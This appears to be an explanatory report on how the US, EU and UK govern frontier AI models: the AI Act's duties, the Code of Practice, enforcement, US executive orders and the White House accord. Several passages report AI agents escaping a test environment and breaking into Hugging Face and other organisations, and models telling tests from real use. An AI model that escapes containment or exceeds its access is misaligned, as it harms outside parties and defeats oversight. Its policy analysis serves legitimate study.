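# Transatlantic governance of frontier AI and its implications for global stability

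## What is frontier AI, and who has power over it in Washington, Brussels and London?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. American companies make nearly all of these models, and people, firms and governments across Europe use them. The United States governs them mostly through presidential orders and state laws. The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act. The United Kingdom left the Union in 2020 and makes its own rules. The United States, the United Kingdom and most EU countries belong to NATO, the Western military alliance, so states that disagree about AI rules have also promised to defend one another.

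### The models and their makers

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, while a narrow one does only one, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Developers build general-purpose models in stages. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, a model learns patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then refines its abilities and behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which partly explains why so few companies try. According to *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025), the United States produced about forty large foundation models in 2025, China around fifteen and the EU about three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the American developers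 mentioned most often, and Mistral AI, in France, is the best-known European one.

By the end of 2025 the leading systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software and act as agents, carrying out chains of actions on a computer with little supervision. In 2026 developers released models capable of powerful cyberattacks, and attention in Washington shifted to security, as eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026) reported. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them.

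There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects competing definitions based on relative capability, dangerous capability or computing power, and notes the view that the term is simply hype. Companies that signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 used a relative definition, under which a frontier model matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. That threshold moves every few months, which makes it awkward to write into a statute.

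Legislators have therefore set thresholds based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP thus exceeds only the European threshold. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

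Training compute is a rough proxy, though, and it becomes outdated. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A deeper problem, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), is that pre-training compute was the early yardstick, but developers now get more of their gains from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and from the computing power a model uses while answering. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to a leading machine-learning conference, would count a model as frontier if it passes either legal threshold or if there is evidence of a dangerous capability, such as autonomous cyber-offence, whatever its compute. This would close the loophole of training a small but dangerous model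 just below the threshold. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 also uses capability, defining "covered frontier models" as those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

Every set of rules also uses the terms "evaluation" and "safeguard". An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do without exact instructions on how to behave. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse requests for malware or watching accounts for signs of misuse. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from tests before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Users can sometimes get past safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model has learned,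 anyone can download them. The safeguards are then easier to remove and nobody can recall the copies, so a legal power to withdraw a model is much more effective when the model runs only on its developer's computers.

### Who can bind a developer in the United States

Congress has the widest power because federal statutes bind developers across the country and, under the Constitution, override conflicting state laws (pre-emption). It has not yet passed a general AI law. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House proposal, reported in June, would have set federal rules and pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

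The president acts by executive order, which is an instruction to the federal government. An order can impose duties on a private company only where a statute or the Constitution already gives the president that authority. President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on a Cold War statute about industrial production, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the most powerful systems share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access to their strongest models. (Since late September 2026 his administration has also written "super intelligence", or SI, where everyone else writes AI.)

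Federal agencies can act on frontier AI without a new law, because Congress has already given them statutes to apply. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department, which administers most controls on the export of civilian technology, ordered that no foreign national should have access to two of Anthropic's models.

States can legislate wherever Congress has not barred them from doing so. California and New York have both passed AI laws, which has left what CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) calls an unresolved tension between state and federal policy. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the study's supporters.) Trump has asked Congress to override the state laws, and Congress has repeatedly refused. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so in 2025 Trump ordered a policy of systematically challenging such laws. Courts decide those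 challenges, as well as whether an agency has exceeded the powers its statute gives it and whether a developer owes damages to someone its product has harmed.

A developer's duties in the United States therefore depend partly on the state and partly on who is president.

### Who can bind a developer in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, then amend and adopt it. For the AI Act, this process took from April 2021 to 2024. Changing the Act requires the same procedure. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). No single office-holder can revoke the Act the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

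The Commission also enforces the rules for frontier models. Its AI Office has sole authority over the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). This is meant to make the best use of centralised expertise (*Recital 162* of the Act). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the European market, according to its help page for the Act.

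Member states have a smaller role. Each designates national authorities, including the market surveillance authorities that check AI products in use, and names one as its point of contact (*Who Oversees AI in the EU*, 2025). In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) sees an advantage in the Commission fining model developers directly, because enforcement of EU data protection law by 27 national systems has been slow and uneven. He also notes that the unit in charge of the most capable models is small. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

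### Why Brussels can regulate a product but not national security

The Union has only the powers its members have given it, and Article 4 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* leaves all others with the member states. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the companion Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that its internal market works. That power clearly covers rules for a chatbot sold in all 27 member states.

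Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". This wording dates from the Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009. *Quo Vadis, CSA2?*, an analysis of a proposed cybersecurity law by the Austrian law firm DORDA, notes that the EU's Court of Justice regards national security as an essential function of the state. The AI Act excludes AI for military, defence and national security purposes, and a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu cites Article 4 as a reason. The EU has a common foreign and security policy, but the member governments run it, mostly by unanimous vote.

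The boundary is less clear in practice than in the treaty. The Court has distinguished between what a state does itself and what it orders companies to do. If a government makes telephone companies store customer data for security reasons, in a field that EU law covers, then EU law applies and the Court can review the measure. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the AI Act's exclusion ignores this distinction and so may conflict with the case law. The distinction could one day matter a good deal for frontier models, because private companies build them.

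If a model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software is sold in the EU, the AI Office can ask the developer for the test results and require it to reduce the risk. The AI Office has no say in what French intelligence does with the same model, or in whether Germany passes on a secret American warning about it. In Washington, one president directs the officials who write export rules, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An American official can take a civil question about a model to Brussels, but has to take a security question to each national capital separately.

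### The United Kingdom

The British Parliament can legislate on both products and national security, and no British court can strike down its statutes. Ministers and regulators act under the powers those statutes give them. The AI Act is not British law, but British companies must follow it when they sell in the EU. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models.

Britain lacks control over the companies. CERRE groups it with Canada, Japan and Singapore as "middle powers", which face concentrated, largely foreign private power and prefer soft law, meaning guidance and agreements without legal penalties. Britain is freer than the Commission to write the rules it wants, but its market is much smaller, so an American developer has less reason to change a product for it.

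### Divergence, crises and stability

Regulatory divergence is a difference between jurisdictions in what the law requires, how authorities enforce it, or both. For example, a developer must give the AI Office access to a model for evaluation on request, but under the June order it may decline to give the American government early access.

The US federal government asks little of AI developers in safety law but intervenes heavily in security and trade, so contrasting a strict Europe with a lax America is too simple. Separating safety law from the other two areas reconciles two accounts of American policy. Chhangani and Kumar describe it as light-touch and Europe's as binding, though they find the two sides closer in their aims than in their policy tools. CERRE, writing a few months later, sees Washington asserting influence over everything from chips and energy to models in order to beat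 China.

Crisis management means keeping a dangerous confrontation or emergency from getting worse, and ending it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev did this partly by exchanging private letters.

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation has a strong reason to strike or escalate first. Two states have it if each keeps its nuclear missiles on submarines the other cannot find, because each can then wait without losing the means to retaliate.

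Strategic stability is broader and also covers calm years. It exists when neither side sees an advantage in starting a war or in racing to build new weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union sought it in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that neither would need ever more missiles to get through the other's defences.

### How a civil rule might reach a crisis

Differences in civil AI rules might affect an international crisis through three routes: access to models, sharing of information, and trust between allies. It is quite possible that none of these matters. Armed forces and intelligence services have their own channels, many of them decades older than any AI law, and the treaty article that keeps Brussels out of national security may also keep disputes about the AI Act out of those channels. However, civilians and security services increasingly depend on the same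 few models from the same few companies.

Delayed or lost access is the easiest harm to picture. If a powerful model reaches Europe late or never, European banks, power companies and cyber agencies must search their own systems for flaws with weaker tools than an attacker may have, and more of those flaws will still be open if a confrontation with a hostile state comes in the meantime. The June 2026 directive shows that a government can cut foreigners off from a model, but it was an American restriction on access and did not result from a difference between two sets of safety rules. Divergence between those rules would cause this harm only if a developer held a model back from Europe because of the AI Act's requirements and the delay lasted long enough to matter.

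Information can also fail to reach other governments, which is harder to notice. The AI Office learns about a model from the documents that developers must give it, while the American and British institutes learn from their own tests. If a power grid failed and only one government knew that testing had shown a certain model could carry out such an attack without human direction, the others might blame a hostile state for an accident or a crime. Christoph reports that an international network that includes the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom is developing shared evaluation methods. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but each government still has to decide whether to pass its results on.

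Trust matters because a government in a crisis often has to act on an ally's warning without seeing the evidence behind it. Disputes over technology could make governments less willing to do so. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to many European countries, and the Trump administration then repealed the rule. Chhangani and Kumar write that such reversals leave European partners "scrambling to adapt". Still, allies have long quarrelled over trade while continuing to share intelligence. Good evidence that AI disputes weaken this trust would be a case in which one government doubted another's warning because of such a dispute and acted differently as a result.

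## What do European rules require of frontier AI developers?

The AI Act requires the developer of a frontier model to document it, test it for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not require a licence. The developer judges whether its model is safe enough to release, and the European Commission can challenge that judgement. The duties, in Articles 51 to 56, apply to any company (a "provider" in the Act) that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it has its headquarters. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute and tests models by agreement with their developers.

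### Which models fall under the strictest rules

Article 51 reserves the strictest duties for models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes in any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page also lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can veto. This is much quicker than amending the Act itself.

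Designation allows the Act to cover dangerous models that are too small to meet its compute threshold. An annex lists the criteria the Commission should weigh. According to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's annotated copy of the rules, these include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and private users, how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use. A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the designation.

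Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The provider can contest the presumption, but only with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company could try this if it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient training run and got a mediocre model.

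### The duties of every provider

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, including those far below the frontier. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt their works out of automated text and data mining, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

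Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider based outside the Union, as most providers of frontier models are, must appoint a representative inside it so that the AI Office has a contact.

### The added duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most capable models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level" (quoted in *GPAI models*, an unofficial guide to the Act). They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

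Systemic risks include cyberattacks, disasters involving nuclear, chemical or biological material, and models that manipulate people, undermine their fundamental rights or escape human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Article 55 sets out these duties in less than a page and does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which providers may use to show compliance until a European technical standard exists. Providers who do not follow the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

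### From identifying a risk to deciding on release

Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Its transparency and copyright chapters elaborate on Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter elaborates on Article 55 and is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

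A developer that follows this chapter first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will assess and manage risk for all its frontier models. It sends the framework to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year.

For each model, the developer then identifies the risks to examine. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. A scenario for cyber offence might be a criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into a hospital's network.

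The developer then analyzes the risk by gathering evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents and expert forecasts, and by running its own evaluations. The testers should get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker would, since a test with weak prompts and no tools may miss abilities that the criminals in the scenario would find. Under the Code, independent outside evaluators should also take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer uses this evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

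The developer then compares the estimate with the limits it set in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these limits are tiers of capability. In the hospital example, the developer might set one tier at finding known flaws in outdated software and a higher one at breaking into well-defended networks without human help. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users may later find better ways to use it.

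If the risk is acceptable, the developer may go ahead. Otherwise, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict who can use it, or hold it back. Safeguards can include refusal training, monitoring, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and giving access first to a small group of vetted customers. The developer must also have security strong enough to stop outsiders and its own staff from stealing the model's weights.

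By the time it releases a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report with the test results, the safeguards, the reasons for releasing it and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. In some cases it may send an interim report and complete it within 15 working days. The Office does not have to approve the report before release. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and can reconsider the decision to release it if new evidence emerges.

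The weak point is that developers set the risk tiers, the safety margin and much of the testing themselves. Two companies could find the same capability, reach opposite decisions, and both comply fully with their own frameworks. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without restricting them. That would help the AI Office compare developers, but the Office would still have to decide which choices are unacceptable.

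### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI, which had objected to the copyright rules, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

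Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but must still comply with Article 55. It has to persuade the Commission that it does so in some other way, without an agreed checklist. Signatories gain predictability, but for most of them the Safety and Security chapter resembles what they had already promised in their own safety policies, so their signatures are weaker evidence of European influence than they seem.

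### What the Commission can do to a provider

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code, as Christoph notes. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

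The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. It would probably lose more if it were ordered to withdraw its best model from the European market, but that would also hurt European customers who had built their work around the model.

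### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) dates the first requests for information to 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The number fits other reports, but the date is probably too late. Euractiv covered the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

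The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how they prevented "humans or AI" from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored a model after its public release.

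These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a formal request and then fine it for failing to respond. Mätzler reads the questions as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their paperwork ready, after a year of cooperative supervision.

### What has followed

The Office soon had more specific incidents to ask about. During the summer, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific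 incidents before.

Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Virkkunen did not name the companies when she described the requests in October. The topics she listed included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

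A legal dispute may decide how much these inquiries can achieve. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers Constantin cites argue that the incidents therefore fall outside it. The Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its release and use. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but an agent's escape from a laboratory test may not count as such testing because the developer did not intend it. EU courts have not yet settled the question. If the lawyers are right, the Commission's powers are weakest while a developer is running its newest model internally, which is when some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared.

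The Act also leaves unclear when a provider must report, because it does not define precisely how severe an incident must be to count as "serious". According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not an episode in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI maintains that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims of attempted exploitation.

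In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. By late November, the enforcement on public record consisted of questions and warnings. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and a premature order struck down in court would do lasting damage. But Hungary has already proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, as Martino Lena mentions, which would be hard to reconcile with a reading of the Act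 that exempts what happens inside them.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office gained its powers. News reports often described it as a delay to the AI Act. For frontier models it delayed almost nothing. The postponed rules mainly concern "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. Companies and governments had complained that the technical standards for such systems were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives these dates:

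| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 56) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
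| AI Office's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment also put the Office in sole charge of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, such as policing and banking. (A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the component that generates its answers.) A company that makes both now deals mainly with one supervisor under the AI Act instead of up to 27. For these systems, the Office can carry out remote and on-site inspections, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It can also impose recurring penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

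### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for vigorous enforcement before August, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office worked on this larger job. She concluded that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The criticism also comes from the political mainstream. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

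The Commission replies that the critics count too narrowly. An official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament who doubted the Office's technical capacity that the safety unit had over 40 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that she also said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office can also call on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

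Nobody disputes that around 40 people work on the safety of frontier models, but there is disagreement over whether that is enough. It may well be enough for sending questionnaires and reading the answers, but testing several companies' models thoroughly at each release would take far more people or a good deal of outside help. Most members of the Scientific Panel have full-time jobs elsewhere. Until the Office can check results itself, it will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it, which is why the November open letter also called for the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

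### The United Kingdom: testing without a statute

Britain has built up its capacity to test AI models without adding legal powers. The government founded what is now AISI inside its technology ministry in 2023 and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, more than the AI Office has in its safety unit. Developers let AISI test some models before release. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

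AISI cannot demand access, order changes, delay a release or fine anyone. If it finds a dangerous capability, it tells the developer and the rest of the British government, and the developer decides what to do. Other British laws apply to particular uses of AI. For instance, the data protection regulator can act if a company misuses personal data, and the communications regulator can act on illegal content online. But no British law requires a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

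There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. A company may show more to a technical partner than to an authority that could use the findings to fine it, and AISI can change its tests as quickly as the models change, without waiting for a new code or standard. But the company can stop cooperating whenever it wants, and developers that are in a hurry or have an embarrassing result to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

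In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised to close this gap with binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the intention that July in the King's Speech, which outlines planned laws. Ministers then postponed the bill, and in 2025 they spoke of preparing a broader one that would also cover copyright. They had published neither by the end of that year. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have set up a new AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

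## What does the United States require of frontier AI developers?

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, report on it or get permission before releasing it. The federal government relies mainly on cooperation, under an executive order of June 2026 and an accord that six companies signed that September. The binding safety duties come from states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The federal approach formally resembles Britain's, but a company risks more by refusing the US government, which controls exports and buys a great deal of software.

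### From one reporting duty to none

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to government. The main exception was a duty on developers to share safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Few if any models were that large at the time, so the duty had hardly begun to apply when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

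The Biden administration also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration kept it, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. CAISI is the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, and it cannot compel them to do anything. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it examines foreign models for hidden dangers. Its mandate also includes guarding American companies against foreign regulation that the Commerce Department considers burdensome, so European officials who work with CAISI on testing are working with a body that is supposed to resist some of their rules.

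The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for less regulation at home but also for measures against foreign adversaries. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, identifies these measures as export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too onerous. The order also raised the possibility of withholding federal grants from states that kept those laws.

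### How the order of 2 June 2026 works

The White House tightened its approach in 2026 as the cyber risks of new models became obvious, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A May draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, but people in the industry objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Trump postponed the signing ceremony. Less than two weeks later, he signed a version with a 30-day window, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

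The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) allows a company to ask the government whether a model it is training counts as a "covered frontier model". A company might ask, for example, if it expects the model to be good at finding flaws in software. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities using classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, then consults other officials and decides whether the model is covered.

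If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days. The company and the government can also choose "trusted partners" together, such as a bank or a power company, which get the model before its public release so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners, although news reports often describe the period as ending with the public release.

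The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen would not qualify. Classifying the threshold is reasonable, since publishing it would show adversaries what American officials can and cannot detect, but it means outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

Three departments lead the design of the benchmarks and the voluntary framework: the Treasury, the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Commerce has only a consultative role, and the order does not mention CAISI, the government's existing civilian body for testing AI. Washington thus moved the testing of the most dangerous cyber models towards the security services.

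The order also told CISA to harden civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies would divide the work of scanning software for flaws, confirm their findings and distribute fixes. The White House has since announced a scheme called Gold Eagle that seems to serve this purpose. According to The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*, the announcement did not name the agency that would run the scheme day to day, explain how information about unrepaired flaws would be protected, or suggest that the scheme could force companies to fix them. Anthropic had agreed to join the clearinghouse.

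The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use it to create a licensing system, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to issue the June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models.

### The unpublished framework

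The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. An official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

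Most of what is known comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. More than a dozen companies were there, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. 高 more cautiously describes participants as still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. There is no official list of participants, so the safest reading is that the largest American developers have accepted the framework in principle.

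By these accounts, the framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where the government logs access in detail, and even the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it. If that is accurate, the limit on employees is stricter than the word "voluntary" suggests, because companies often use new models internally well before selling them.

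The framework does not currently cover models with downloadable weights. Some companies that make them worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most concern US officials, but this matters less than it seems because Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American security review, and American agencies can download and test the models without asking them.

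### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House lunch he hosted for technology executives. The company signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

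Under the one-page accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into outside systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of them and make sure problems get fixed. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the option of making the measures law later.

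The accord contains no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the whole of the EU's Code of Practice. Meta signed the accord but refused the Code. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies signed only the Code.

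### The Super Intelligence Force

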